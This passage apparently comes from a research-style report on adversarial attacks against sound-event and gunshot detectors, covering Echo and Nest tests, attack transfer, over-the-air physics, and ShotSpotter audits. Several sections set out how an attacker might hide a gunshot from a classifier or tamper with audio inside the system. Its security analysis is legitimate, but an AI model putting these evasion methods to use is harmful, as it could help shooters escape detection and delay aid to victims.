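An informal test of an Amazon Echo, published by the magazine *Family Handyman*, found the reverse. In *5 Amazon Echo Security Features, Tested*, Ingolfsland (2020) reports that the Echo didn't detect any of the pieces of glass, of various sizes, that the testers broke near it. It recognised breaking glass only when they played sound effects from a smartphone. The article doesn't give the number of pieces or sound effects, so there is no detection rate to compare with the Nest trial.

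If a phone playing the sound of breaking glass can set off one product, poor reproduction can't be the whole reason the recordings failed on the other. The detectors may rely on different features of the sound, or the recordings may have differed. Neither test used the same recordings on both products.

The kind of glass also matters. Amazon Science's *The science behind an Amazon Echo feature that helped save a puppy* reports that a construction crew broke hundreds of windows in a rented warehouse to provide training data. News 5 Cleveland's *How Alexa knows the difference* adds that Amazon employees also broke wine glasses and drinking glasses. Its headline is about telling a window from a wine glass, which suggests that Amazon used some of these sounds to train the system on what to ignore. Google likewise says its feature listens for a breaking window. A detector that ignores a dropped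 tumbler may be working as intended, so a miss counts against it only if the test sound resembles a window breaking.

The Echo did much better with smoke alarms, detecting them in all the magazine's tests. Alarms give a detector more sound to analyse. According to Amazon Science, a breaking window is over in two to three seconds, while an alarm can sound for 30 seconds or longer, and the software looks for repeating patterns over a longer period. If a detector had only a 20% chance of recognising an alarm in any three-second stretch, it would still detect 89% of 30-second alarms, assuming the ten stretches were independent. Steady noise would affect all ten alike, so the real benefit of a longer sound would be smaller.

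This could make the sound of an alarm harder to hide than the sound of a breaking window, but none of these tests tried to hide an alarm. The magazine didn't add noise in its test, and the Nest trial's noise results cover only breaking glass.

### Two checks before an alert

Amazon's system runs a small recurrent network on the Echo. If the network detects one of the chosen sounds, the Echo sends the audio to a more powerful model in the cloud, and the customer gets an alert only if that model also detects the sound.

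The second check is meant to prevent false alarms, but it also causes some missed detections. Suppose each model recognises 90% of breaking windows and wrongly accepts 5% of other sounds. If their errors were independent, the two together would detect 81% of windows and accept 0.25% of other sounds. In practice, the two models will often misclassify the same sounds, so the second check would miss fewer windows and prevent fewer false alarms than these figures suggest.

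An attacker can hide a sound from a two-stage detector by fooling either model, but has to fool both models to fake a sound. In Ntalampiras's single classifier, threats were much easier to fake than to hide. Adding a second model could reduce or even reverse that difference, but nobody appears to have published an attack on a two-stage sound detector.

Amazon Science says that its methods have minimised the error rate, but doesn't state the rate. It cites a family whose Echo reported a smoke alarm in December 2020 while they were visiting a neighbour, which helped them save their dog. One success doesn't show how often the system misses an alarm.

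### Few newer tests

The Echo and Nest tests date from 2020 and 2021, and the companies may have changed their models several times since. Both still offer sound detection. Amazon's *Sound Detection FAQs* describes alerts, off by default, for smoke alarms, carbon monoxide alarms and breaking glass. Google's *Learn about sound detection for speakers & displays* covers the same three sounds and lists a 2026 speaker as compatible. It warns that the feature "isn't a replacement for an alarm system" and can't contact emergency services, but it gives no detection rates.

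No independent test of the current versions appears to have been published, with or without noise. Recent research on household sounds doesn't replace such a test. *RealDESED* (2026) is a collection of recordings that people made at home with phones, tablets and other everyday devices, so it is closer to real conditions than studio recordings are. Its 15 classes include windows opening and closing, keys and light switches, but not breaking glass or smoke alarms.

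A better model for a noise test is the MIVIA Audio Events collection, which *An Analysis of Untrained Deep Reservoir Networks for Audio Surveillance* (2026) uses to compare networks. Its test set has 1,800 each of glass breaks, gunshots and screams, mixed with background noise at several known SNRs. It also has almost seven hours of background, so researchers can count false alarms as well as missed events. With 1,800 glass breaks, a detection rate of 33% would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, compared with more than 20 in the Nest trial.

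The collection can't replace tests with real glass. Researchers would have to play its recordings to a household device through a loudspeaker, and the Nest devices detected none of the recordings that dos Santos and Nilizadeh played to them.

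## Whether attacks carry over to unknown models and through the air

Most of the attacks that changed how sounds were labelled in the laboratory needed the model's internal parameters and a digital file to edit. An outsider who wants to fool a commercial gunshot detector usually has neither. They could calculate the change on their own model and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on the detector, or they could try to use the detector's outputs to find a change that works. Unless they can access the audio inside the system, they also have to play the change through the air.

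### Why a change made for one model can fool another

Two networks that learn from similar recordings may come to rely on the same parts of a spectrogram. In the linear example, the attack moves each of the 3,920 values in the direction that works against one model. Suppose that this direction also works against a second model for a share p of the values, and that all the weight differences are the same size. The second model's score gap then moves by

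(2p − 1) × 39.2ε.

If p is 0.5, the effects cancel, as they do with random noise. If p is 0.6, a fifth of the effect remains, so closing a gap of 6.9 takes an ε of 0.88 instead of 0.18. Adversarial examples can therefore carry over between weakly related models, but the change has to be several times larger than the smallest one that fools the first model.

Experiments on sound classifiers broadly fit this pattern. *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* tested the untargeted examples made for each of five models on the other four. The transfer rate was 5% to 10% among three models that came from one research team and computed their log-Mel spectrograms in the same way, and about 3% or less in every other pairing. The changes to the audio were very faint, mostly around 50 decibels below the original sound.

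In *A Study on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (2020), Subramanian, Pankajakshan and colleagues allowed much louder changes to the recordings. They used a targeted Carlini and Wagner attack on one of the three related models, a convolutional network, and succeeded on 1,479 of 1,600 recordings. They then tested the altered recordings on the other four models, leaving out those that each model misclassified even without the attack.

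| Second model | Gave any wrong label | Gave the attacker's chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional recurrent network | 41.4% | 23.6% |
| Gated convolutional network | 43.9% | 30.6% |
| DenseNet, log-Mel input | 8.9% | 0.2% |
| DenseNet, waveform input | 4.5% | 0.2% |

The signal-to-noise ratio averaged between 27 and 30 decibels, so the changes had roughly 14 times the amplitude of those made for the same network in 2019. The louder changes probably explain much of the rise from about 6% to over 40%, though the attack also pushed the first model further towards the wrong label before stopping.

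Even the low DenseNet rates may overstate transfer, because plain noise can change labels too. Subramanian, Benetos and Sandler (2019), in *Robustness of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, added white noise to unattacked recordings and tested them on the same five models. Noise at 20 decibels changed 13% of the labels, and noise at 40 decibels changed 2%. Random noise at just under 30 decibels might therefore change about as many labels as the attacks did (4.5% or 8.9%). The chosen-label column supports this reading. If 8.9% of the labels changed at random to one of the 40 wrong labels, 0.2% would match the attacker's choice, which is the published figure.

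Subramanian and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to how each computes its input. The log-Mel DenseNet uses the same 64 frequency bands as the attacked network but starts a new frame four times as often. It also has a different architecture and comes from another team, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. Changing how the attacked network normalised its input had almost no effect.

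An attacker might try to improve transfer by training a model to imitate the detector's scores. When the researchers tested this, transfer to the log-Mel DenseNet rose only from 8.9% to 12.2%. Imitating the recurrent network left its transfer rate at 41.4% and cut the share of attacks that produced the attacker's chosen label from 23.6% to 9.2%. They trained these imitations without one of the original techniques, which may have hurt the results.

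Transfer rates varied a lot by class. Fireworks transferred best to the recurrent network, at 88%, but the paper gives no figure for gunshots. Before the attack, confidence in the correct label averaged 0.59 for recordings that transferred to this network and 0.74 for those that didn't. A faint or unusual gunshot may therefore be easier to hide from an unknown model than a clear one.

### Higher rates on edited spectrograms

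In *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models*, Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2022) found transfer rates of 48% to 77%, well above those in the other studies. They tested three image-recognition networks on three collections of everyday sounds, including UrbanSound8K. Averaging their results over the collections and pairs of networks gives 58% for MFCCs, 62% for plain spectrograms and 69% for wavelet spectrograms, which use short pulses instead of sine waves to measure frequency.

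These rates were measured under easier conditions for the attacker. The attacks changed the spectrogram directly, and both networks in each comparison received the same kind of spectrogram, so none of the changes could be lost in conversion to audio or to a different kind of spectrogram. The paper averages over six attacks of widely varying strength and doesn't say how large the transferred changes were, or whether the rates exclude sounds that the second network already got wrong.

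The researchers recommend MFCCs, which Wang and colleagues' wildlife prototype uses, because adversarial examples transferred least between networks trained on them. But a 58% transfer rate would still be a serious weakness, and an attacker might not know which input a detector uses.

When Esmaeilpour and colleagues attacked waveforms instead, they found that multiplying the attacked recording by a small random number, which in effect changes its volume, restored the correct label. They give no success rate for this test, but an attack that fails when the volume changes would be of little use through the air, where volume depends on distance.

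### Newer evidence from speech

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns speech and also suggests that faint changes transfer poorly. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) attacked networks that remove noise from speech, placing the changes where a listener is least likely to hear them. These attacks generally failed on networks with a different architecture. A change calculated on two versions of one network made the output of a third version sound worse but left it intelligible. Transfer improved when the recordings had more background noise or echo, presumably because these can hide a larger change, so a noisy street might also help an attacker.

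Attacks transfer better between models in the same family. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tested adversarial recordings made for a small version of Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser. The recordings also caused errors in a smaller and a larger version in almost every setting, even with defences. People could still understand the speech, transcribing it with a word error rate of only 5.47%.

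Attackers can also prepare for an unknown model. The survey *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025) describes how Kim and colleagues linked transfer to models' sensitivity to noise. They made examples more transferable by adding random noise at each step of the calculation, so that the result didn't depend on fine details. *FoeGlass* (2026) found considerable transfer between detectors of fake speech, but it generated entirely new speech, an option that someone hiding a real gunshot doesn't have.

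It is unknown whether any commercial gunshot detector is similar enough to a public model for attacks to transfer. The 2020 results suggest that attacks could transfer to a detector from another team, with a different input stage, much less often than the 40% rates imply.

### Learning from a detector's answers

The attack in *SirenAttack* doesn't need a substitute model. It starts with a set of random noises, adds each to the recording and runs the results through the target model to get its scores. It then adjusts each noise towards that noise's best version so far and towards the best noise in the whole set. This method, called particle swarm optimisation, repeats until a noise produces the chosen label or the attack reaches its limit.

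The researchers used this method to make threatening sounds classify as normal in at least 80% of attempts. A successful attack on a sound event took between four and a half and ten minutes on average. Their experimental settings allowed up to 225,000 queries for one recording (25 noises × 30 steps × 300 rounds), though many attacks must have needed far fewer.

Few attackers could query a deployed gunshot detector this way. The attack needs the score for every class to measure whether a noise has moved the result slightly closer to the target class. A detector that only raises an alert gives far less information, and the alert goes to the operator rather than the attacker. Every failed attempt with a threatening sound could also bring a response.

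*SirenAttack* faced this problem with commercial speech services, which return only the final text. The researchers thought it would be very difficult to attack these directly with noise that people wouldn't notice, so they took 500 spoken commands they had altered to fool their own network and submitted them to six speech recognisers. Google's returned the attacker's chosen word 10% of the time, and Sphinx, the most vulnerable, 39.6%. The researchers didn't test transfer with sound events, so the success rates of 80% or more apply only to models that return their scores.

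### Compression, noise and echo

An adversarial recording may not reach the classifier exactly as the attacker made it. To test the effect, Subramanian and colleagues altered adversarial examples from the 2019 study in ways that playing a file and recording it on a phone might. They added echo using the measured acoustics of a large hall. The table gives averages over the five models and four attacks, along with the effect of the same processing on unattacked recordings.

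| Processing | Attacked: kept the wrong label | Attacked: regained the correct label | Attacked: got a third label | Unattacked: kept the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3, 320 kilobits per second | 91.6% | 8.3% | 0.2% | 100% |
| MP3, 48 kilobits per second | 45.0% | 50.2% | 4.8% | 94.0% |
| Resampling to 16 kHz and back | 42.4% | 47.9% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| White noise at 40 dB | 31.7% | 63.7% | 4.6% | 97.9% |
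| White noise at 20 dB | 3.4% | 73.7% | 22.9% | 86.7% |
| Large-hall echo | 4.1% | 67.1% | 28.8% | 82.9% |

The wrong label almost never survived echo or the louder noise. But the adversarial changes averaged 50 to 56 decibels below the sound, so noise 20 decibels below it had at least 30 times their amplitude. The attacks were also designed to find small changes that worked on one exact file, without allowing for later processing. The researchers point out that an attacker has room to make the changes louder.

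Su and colleagues' attack on sound event detectors used far louder changes, at about 20 decibels for one detector and 14 for the other. When they added random noise to the attacked recordings, the share of target cells that the attack changed fell only from 82% to 80% for the first detector and from 92% to 81% for the second.

Someone hiding a gunshot can accept any benign label, not only the one the attack targeted. The hall echo removed most of the attack's effect, but 33% of the attacked recordings still had a wrong label of some kind afterward, compared with 17% of the unattacked ones.

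On the convolutional network, echo and noise at 20 decibels each restored the correct label to almost 60% of attacked recordings overall, but to none of the attacked gunshots. The test used only six gunshots, each attacked in two ways. Subramanian and colleagues don't say how the network labelled the same gunshots with echo or noise but no attack. If it misclassified those as well, the echo or noise was enough to cause the errors without the attack.

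### What speech attacks achieved through the air

*Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) distinguishes attacks "over the line", in which the model receives a file, from attacks over the air, in which a loudspeaker plays the sound to a microphone. An attack that works over the line can fail over the air. One earlier attack worked only through the loudspeaker system used to create it, and another required the attacker to know about both the loudspeaker and the victim's equipment.

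*AS2T* (2022) describes what the air and equipment do to the sound. Loudspeakers and microphones strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. Traffic, voices or music add noise, and reflections overlap with the direct sound. An attacker can allow for these effects by simulating them while calculating the perturbation. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, did this for speech recognition. Instead of solving the problem for one exact file, such an attack looks for the δ that solves

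minimise the average of L(h(x + δ), t) over many simulated playback conditions h.

In one study, adversarial recordings fooled a speech recogniser when played aloud, and people in a listening test didn't notice the attack. Attacks through the air are therefore possible, at least for speech.

The distances in such experiments can be very short. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes a collection of attacks on systems that recognise speakers by their voices. The researchers recorded it in a soundproof studio, with the microphone 0.3 metres from the loudspeaker, to study the equipment without interference from the surroundings. But a city gunshot sensor may be 500 metres from the source, where the spreading of the sound alone would make it about 64 decibels quieter than at 0.3 metres.

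A more basic difference is that the loudspeaker in a speech attack plays the speech and the perturbation together. The equipment and the room alter both in the same way, and their relative timing and loudness stay fixed wherever the microphone is. Someone hiding a gunshot can control only the perturbation. The sensor receives

g(x) + h(δ),

where g describes the path from the gun and h the path from the loudspeaker. Both paths are different for each sensor. A spoken command also lasts long enough for an attack to spread small changes over many syllables, while a muzzle blast is over within milliseconds.

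The speech results are more relevant to false alarms, since a loudspeaker could play a benign sound and its perturbation together. But an attacker with a loudspeaker could cause a false alarm more easily by playing a recorded gunshot.

### A loudspeaker against a muzzle blast

Maher measured levels of about 115 to 150 decibels at three metres in front of a gun. Suppose that a loudspeaker produces 100 decibels at the same distance. If two sounds of the same frequency differ by D decibels, the weaker one can raise their combined level by at most

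20 × log₁₀(1 + 10^(−D/20)) decibels.

For the quietest gun, D is 15 and the loudspeaker can raise the level by up to 1.4 decibels, or lower it by up to 1.7 if its sound arrives exactly out of step. That is close to the 1.8 decibels that would change the label in the linear example. For the loudest gun, D is 50 and the change is at most 0.03 decibels, which would barely change the spectrogram. These figures are only a rough guide because they are calculated as if the blast were a steady tone.

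A loudspeaker has more influence over the quiet parts of the recording, such as the moments before the shot and the fading echo, because the blast doesn't drown out the added sound there. The white-noise tests showed that adding sound to these parts can be enough to make some networks miss a gunshot. However, a loudspeaker can't lower values as a digital perturbation can, and this limit may also have made Ntalampiras's saliency map attack less effective.

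A loudspeaker can remove the blast only by cancelling it with an equally loud sound of opposite pressure. Even if the loudness matches perfectly, reducing a 1,000-hertz component to a tenth of its amplitude requires timing accurate to within 16 microseconds, in which sound travels about five millimetres. Headphones can cancel noise because the loudspeaker is right next to the ear, but a gun and a separate loudspeaker can't stay aligned this precisely at sensors in several directions.

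Timing also causes problems for attacks that don't rely on cancellation. If the gun and the loudspeaker are a distance d apart, their sounds reach a faraway sensor with a difference of

Δt = (d / c) × cos θ,

where c is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second, and θ is the angle between the sensor's direction and the line joining the two sources. At three metres apart, the difference is up to 8.7 milliseconds. A sensor directly in line with them gets one sound 8.7 milliseconds early, a sensor off to the side gets both at once, and a sensor at the opposite end gets the first sound 8.7 milliseconds late.

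The alignment can therefore vary by about 17 milliseconds between sensors. With the settings that Gurny and Quinn found best for classifying gunshots, this is more than three spectrogram frames. Placing the sources closer together reduces the difference, but at 30 centimetres it can still be 0.9 milliseconds, almost a full cycle of a 1,000-hertz tone. The relative loudness also varies, because a gun is quieter from behind.

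A perturbation might still work without exact alignment. Abdoli and colleagues' universal perturbations worked on city recordings in which the sounds presumably started at different moments. An attacker could also simulate random delays and levels when designing the perturbation, as speech attacks do with echo. But the same perturbation would have to work on every sensor that might pick up the shot, so it would probably have to be louder.

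No published test appears to have played a computed perturbation through a loudspeaker to hide a live gunshot. The Nest trial used real breaking glass, but with ordinary noise instead of a computed perturbation. Given the physics, reliably fooling several outdoor sensors looks very difficult, especially when the gun is loud. The physics is less reassuring for a single indoor alarm, where the attacker has only one microphone to fool and the threatening sound may be much quieter than a gunshot.

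### Changing the audio inside the system

Most of these limits disappear if an intruder can alter the audio after the microphone has recorded it, inside the device or on the data link to the classifier. The intruder can then lower values as well as raise them, and the perturbation no longer has to travel separately from the shot. It arrives exactly as calculated unless the system compresses the audio afterwards. Laboratory attacks on sound files are much better evidence for this situation than for attacks played through a loudspeaker in the street.

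The intruder would still need the model or a good substitute. They would also have to act before the system classifies the shot. Bhattacharya and colleagues' method might be fast enough, and a universal perturbation can be prepared in advance.

However, an intruder with this much control could discard the recording or replace it with ordinary street noise. Neither requires any knowledge of the classifier, and a replacement leaves no bang for a reviewer to hear. Missing audio might prompt an inspection, but replacing the recording would address that without an adversarial perturbation. In a network, the intruder would also have to alter the audio from every unit that could report the shot, or gain access to the central processor.

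An adversarial perturbation is more useful to someone who can supply a file but can't interfere with the software that checks it. *SirenAttack* defends its file-based tests on these grounds, since online services check the audio people upload. An outsider normally can't supply a file to a system that listens through a surveillance microphone.

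## What the record of deployed gunshot detection says about the risk

The surveillance microphones an attacker is most likely to face are part of ShotSpotter. Police use the system in more than 180 cities, according to *ShotSpotter Frequently Asked Questions* by SoundThinking, the company called ShotSpotter until 2023. Outsiders can't test the system's secret classifier, but company documents and official audits describe the steps around it. The audits also record what police found after alerts and some of the shots the system missed.

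### From sensor to police officer

ShotSpotter's sensors sit on light poles and similar structures. A company witness put the usual density at 15 to 20 sensors per square mile, according to *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (Max, 2023), a critical law review article by a public defender. The City of San Francisco (2021) gave 20 to 25. According to the New York City Police Department (NYPD) policy on the system, *ShotSpotter* (2026), at least three sensors must pick up a sudden, sharp sound before the system sends its time, its location and a short recording to the company.

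The software locates a sound from the times it reaches different sensors. If one sensor picks up a bang a second before another, the source was about 340 metres closer to the first. That difference places the source on a curve, and a third sensor adds a second curve that crosses the first. Buildings make this less reliable, because a sound that bounces off a wall arrives late. Max cites research in which the usual error was 10 to 25 metres, but the accuracy of direction estimates could fall below 40% when sensors had no clear line to the shooter.

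Next, the software classifies the sound. According to ShotSpotter (2021), it turns several features of the sound into pictures, combines them into one mosaic and feeds the mosaic to a neural network of the kind normally used to classify images. Such networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples too, but an attacker would struggle to build a good copy of this one without knowing what the mosaic contains.

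In its draft policy, the NYPD stated that ShotSpotter doesn't use artificial intelligence or machine learning. It removed the statement from the final version after members of the public pointed out that the industry has no standard definition of either term.

Finally, a reviewer at SoundThinking decides whether to alert the police. The company says the reviewer plays recordings from several sensors, studies the waveforms and checks which sensors picked up the sound. It promises an alert within 60 seconds of the shot, and alerts in New York took 43 seconds on average in June 2023.

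Flock Safety, best known for licence-plate readers, sells a competing detector called Raven. *Gunshot Detection*, an overview by the digital-rights group EFF, describes how such systems generally work: sensors pick up a loud noise, software compares it with the acoustic signature of a gunshot, and police get the time and place if the two match. EFF describes Raven as an audio device that monitors for possible gunshots, but does not explain how it classifies sounds or whether a person checks them.

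### Do reviewers hear what the software rejects?

A reviewer who hears only the sounds that the software labelled as gunfire can stop a false alarm caused by a firework, but can't catch a gunshot that the software labelled as something else.

The documents differ on whether human reviewers check sounds that the classifier rejects. ShotSpotter wrote in 2021 that reviewers examine "the incidents provided by the machine classifier", and San Francisco described software that highlights possible gunshots for analysts to assess. Both descriptions suggest that reviewers don't receive rejected sounds. But according to the NYPD, analysts review "all incident data", and Max cites court testimony that they change labels from gunshot to non-gunshot and the reverse.

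A murder case in Chicago shows that at least some sounds that the software labels as harmless still reach a reviewer. The Associated Press reported that the software labelled a sound as a firecracker with 98% confidence, and that a reviewer quickly changed the label to gunshot. The defendant, Michael Williams, spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for lack of evidence.

The system rejects some sounds without human review. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024) defines a false negative as a shooting that company staff wrongly classified as something else, or that the system "automatically dismissed". Human review therefore offers some protection against an attack that hides gunshots, but the company hasn't said which sounds the system dismisses on its own. An attacker who made a gunshot classify as one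 of those sounds would only have to fool the software.

A computed perturbation is unlikely to fool a reviewer who hears the bang, but the reviewer can still make ordinary mistakes. Maher, who has studied many gunshot recordings, told the Associated Press that some are obvious while others are a "ping" that listeners can talk themselves into hearing as a shot. A confidential company manual told reviewers to consider whether a sound has the cadence of gunfire and whether its pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree". New reviewers get two to six weeks of on-the-job mentoring, according to Max.

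In 2021 the company said that its reviewers disagreed with the software about 10% of the time. This figure combines corrections in both directions, so it doesn't show how often reviewers caught a gunshot that the software had labeled as another sound, or how often they were right. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic scientist, told the Associated Press that the company should test whether the software and a reviewer together do better than the software alone.

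### What police found after the alerts

Chicago's Inspector General examined tens of thousands of alerts in a 2021 report and concluded that they "rarely produce evidence of a gun-related crime" (quoted in Tuccille, *Roanoke Removes Gunshot Detectors Months After Approving Them*). The totals in the table below come from the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2022), which campaigns against surveillance. The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, found no evidence of a gun incident after 88.7% of Chicago's initial responses, according to the University of Michigan (2022).

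New York's auditors compared alerts with the NYPD's record of what officers found. Police count a shooting as confirmed if they find a gun, ballistic evidence, video, a witness or a victim, if they make an arrest, or if someone reports the shooting to 911. They confirmed 20% of alerts in July 2022, 17% in September 2022, and between 8% and 13% in the first six months of 2023. The auditors didn't choose these months at random. They picked July 2022, for example, because ShotSpotter's performance under its contract had been lowest then.

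*Detroit Is Spending Millions on Gunshot Detection Tech* (Ramjee and Wong, 2026) reports the Detroit figures, which come from a study that was still under peer review that year.

| City and period | Alerts | What police recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, audit published in 2021 | 50,176 | 244 arrests (0.5%), 152 guns recovered (0.3%) |
| New York, June 2023 | 940 | 122 confirmed (13%), 771 unconfirmed (82%), 47 unfounded (5%) |
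| Detroit, February 2018 to November 2022 | 5,853 | 2 alerts with an arrest (0.03%), 798 with a gun recovered (13.6%) |

The share of alerts with a recovered gun was about 45 times higher in Detroit than in Chicago, while arrests were far rarer in Detroit. The two cities more likely linked guns and arrests to alerts in different ways, since a difference in the detector's accuracy could hardly produce both results. Detroit police also recovered guns after 798 alerts but made an arrest after only two, which is odd unless the records leave out arrests made later.

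Detroit's police chief, Todd Bettison, says the alerts help officers respond quickly and solve cases. He has given two figures for arrests in 2025, 256 at a budget briefing and 78 at a council meeting. The police department didn't explain the difference when Ramjee and Wong asked. According to Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter*, the company credits the system with a 26% drop in fatal shootings and a 43% drop in shots fired in Detroit in 2022. But the study found no measurable effect on non-fatal shootings, homicide arrests or average response times.

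### Why an unconfirmed alert may still be real

An unconfirmed alert may still have been a real gunshot, because someone can fire a gun into the air, pick up the casings and leave before police arrive. SoundThinking told Security Management, a trade magazine, that treating every unconfirmed alert as false is "erroneous". The NYPD says its record covers only the first investigation, so an alert can stay unconfirmed even if evidence turns up later.

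Taking the police categories at face value, at least 13% of New York's alerts in June 2023 were real, and at least 5% were false. The other 82% could be either. How many were real depends on how often a real shooting leaves something that police can confirm:

share of alerts that were real = share confirmed / share of real shootings that police confirm.

If police confirm half of all real shootings, 26% of the alerts were real. If they confirm a fifth, the answer is 65%.

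The company's own figures give a rough estimate of how many alerts were for real gunfire. SoundThinking says people report only 20% of gunfire to 911, and 89 of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023 had a 911 call. If those 89 were a fifth of the real shootings behind the alerts, there were about 445 real shootings, or 47% of all the alerts. That would make about 53% of the alerts false, well below 87%. The share of real shootings would be higher if police failed to match some calls to alerts, and lower if people report more than a fifth of gunfire.

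This is hard to reconcile with the company's claim of 97% accuracy between 2019 and 2021, with a false-positive rate below 0.5%. That rate counts only the errors that customers report, so an unconfirmed alert counts as correct unless police tell the company otherwise. The company commissioned a study that supported the 97% figure, but according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the study relied on the same police reports and didn't test the system. In New York, unfounded alerts alone made up 5% of the June 2023 total, ten times the claimed maximum. June may be a bad month because of fireworks, and one month can't refute an average over three years and many cities, but the gap suggests that customers don't report every false alarm they find.

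The audit's 13% is a share of alerts, which critics can misread too. Gurny and Quinn describe it as ShotSpotter's true positive rate, which normally means the share of gunshots that a system detects. A system that detected every gunshot and also reported every firework could have the same 13%, and so could one that missed most gunshots.

### Counting the shots that raised no alert

An alert record can't include a shot that raised no alert. To count those, someone has to learn of the shooting another way and tell the company. New York's contract uses such reports to calculate performance:

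performance = alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + false negatives).

A missed shooting is a confirmed outdoor shooting that the system didn't detect at all. A false negative is one that the sensors picked up but the software or a reviewer dismissed. ShotSpotter met its 90% performance target almost everywhere in 2022 except Manhattan, where it fell short in eight of twelve months. Manhattan's monthly figures for that year add up to 1,518 alerts, 156 missed shootings and 57 false negatives, a performance of 88%.

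The formula overstates the system's performance because it counts all alerts, confirmed or not, but only the misses that police could confirm, so every false alarm improves the score. If 8% to 20% of Manhattan's alerts were confirmed shootings, the range the auditors found in their sampled months, the system would have detected between 121 and 304 confirmed shootings and missed 213, a detection rate of 36% to 59%. This estimate is rough because the 8% to 20% range covers the whole city and comes mostly from 2023.

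The split between the two kinds of error is more useful for judging the risk of an attack. About three-quarters of the known failures in Manhattan happened before classification, because the sensors never registered the shooting. The company blamed noise and the density and construction of buildings, and said it had moved and replaced sensors in Harlem. A successful hiding attack on the classifier would instead add to the 57 false negatives. The audit doesn't separate the shootings dismissed by the software from those dismissed by a reviewer.

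Chicago police emailed SoundThinking at least 575 times in 2023 to report missed or wrongly located shootings, according to Type Investigations (2024). In one of the worst known misses, in December 2022, the company's sensors failed to detect a shooting in which someone fired 55 rounds and wounded two men, South Side Weekly reported. The newspaper also found internal emails in which executives blamed sensors that weren't working and said they couldn't admit this to the city. SoundThinking told Type Investigations that its performance in Chicago consistently exceeded what it had promised.

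### If a real shot stays hidden

A gunshot hidden from the detector most endangers the people it wounds, because help may come later or not at all. The delay depends mainly on whether someone calls 911.

SoundThinking (2024) argues that few people report gunfire, citing a police report that 75% to 80% of shots-fired incidents in New York go unreported and a Brookings Institution study for a national figure of more than 80%. The City of San Francisco (2021) reported that people called 911 about only 15% of gunfire in 2019. Yet 73% of New York's confirmed shootings in June 2023 had a 911 call.

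Part of the difference comes from what each figure counts. Dividing the same 89 shootings with a 911 call by all 940 alerts, as if every alert were gunfire, gives only 9%. The 73% figure is too high for gunfire in general, because 911 calls are among the evidence used to confirm shootings. People are probably also more likely to call about a shooting with a victim than about shots into the air.

When someone reports a shooting, losing the alert delays police by a minute or more. In June 2023, officers reached the scene an average of 3 minutes and 50 seconds after an alert, and 5 minutes and 28 seconds after a 911 call about shots outdoors. Including the 43 seconds the company needs to issue an alert, the difference is 55 seconds plus the time the caller waits before calling, which the NYPD points out may be minutes.

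The delay could be much longer for the 33 confirmed shootings (27%) that nobody reported to 911. A company representative quoted in the AI Incident Database says that ShotSpotter has led Chicago police to hundreds of wounded people when nobody had called 911. If an attack hid a shooting like that from the system, help would come only if a patrol passed by or someone found the victim later.

Installing a detector may also weaken the backup that 911 calls provide. The Detroit study found that ShotSpotter discouraged people from reporting gunshots, and the University of Michigan notes that calls about gunfire fell in the parts of St. Louis where police installed such a system. Residents may assume that the sensors have already alerted the police. SoundThinking advises people to call 911 whether or not their city has ShotSpotter.

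Cameras are of limited help when the system misses a gunshot. ShotSpotter can automatically turn a camera towards gunfire it detects, and NYPD staff can view the location of an alert through street cameras, but neither happens without an alert. A camera already recording the right place could still help investigators afterwards, but it wouldn't bring an ambulance sooner unless someone was watching.

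### If police respond to a false alarm

A false alarm mainly harms people near the supposed shot. In Dayton, Ohio, officers who responded to an alert found no casings, victims or witnesses, but stopped and searched Christopher Carter because he was walking nearby. They found drugs, and he went to prison. Max argues that the search was unconstitutional, and cites a federal ruling that an alert alone doesn't justify stopping whoever is in the area.

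Chicago's Inspector General documented more than 1,000 police stops over a 17-month period that began with a gunshot alert. Some officers treated frequent past alerts in an area as an extra reason to stop or pat down someone there. Repeated false alarms could therefore lead to more stops and pat-downs of residents long after the alarms themselves.

Officers who expect a gunman may also be quicker to shoot. South Side Weekly recounts that Chicago police killed 13-year-old Adam Toledo in 2021 while responding to an alert. His death shows that a response can be dangerous whether or not the alert is correct. SoundThinking says "zero data" support the claim that its alerts put police on high alert or create dangerous situations. It says officers arrive better informed.

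False alarms also use up police time. New York officers spent about 427 hours at the scenes of unconfirmed and unfounded alerts in June 2023, or roughly half an hour per alert. Some of that time went to real shootings that left no evidence. The NYPD says it doesn't pay overtime for this work, because officers already on patrol respond.

Operators could limit the harm by checking live camera footage or noticing that nobody has called 911. But a lack of calls is weak evidence because so much gunfire goes unreported, and police are unlikely to ignore an alert just because nobody called.

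In Chicago, according to a court brief that Max quotes, every police district where more than 65% of residents are Black or Latino had ShotSpotter, and no district with a white majority did. Residents of the districts with ShotSpotter would bear most of the harm from false alarms and from gunshots that an attack hides from the system.

### Which cities are keeping the systems

Cities have made opposite decisions about gunshot detection in 2026. SoundThinking (2026) announced renewals in the second quarter worth more than $23 million, including five years in Albuquerque and three in Worcester, Massachusetts. The total also includes a contract for a police search engine.

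Detroit's four-year, $7 million contract was due to expire on 30 June. SoundThinking, Motorola Solutions and Eagle Protection Agency bid to provide the next system. Police asked for a nine-month extension, costing about $2 million, while the city decided. In June the request was still before a council committee whose three members had all expressed doubts.

Cape Town ended its ShotSpotter programme in mid-2026, although the council said it was reviewing a renewal. Oosterwyk and his colleagues, who study information systems, report that the system logged 3,893 alerts in the 2024/25 financial year and that recorded gunfire was about 30% lower than the year before. Without an independent audit, nobody can tell whether there was less gunfire or the system missed more of it.

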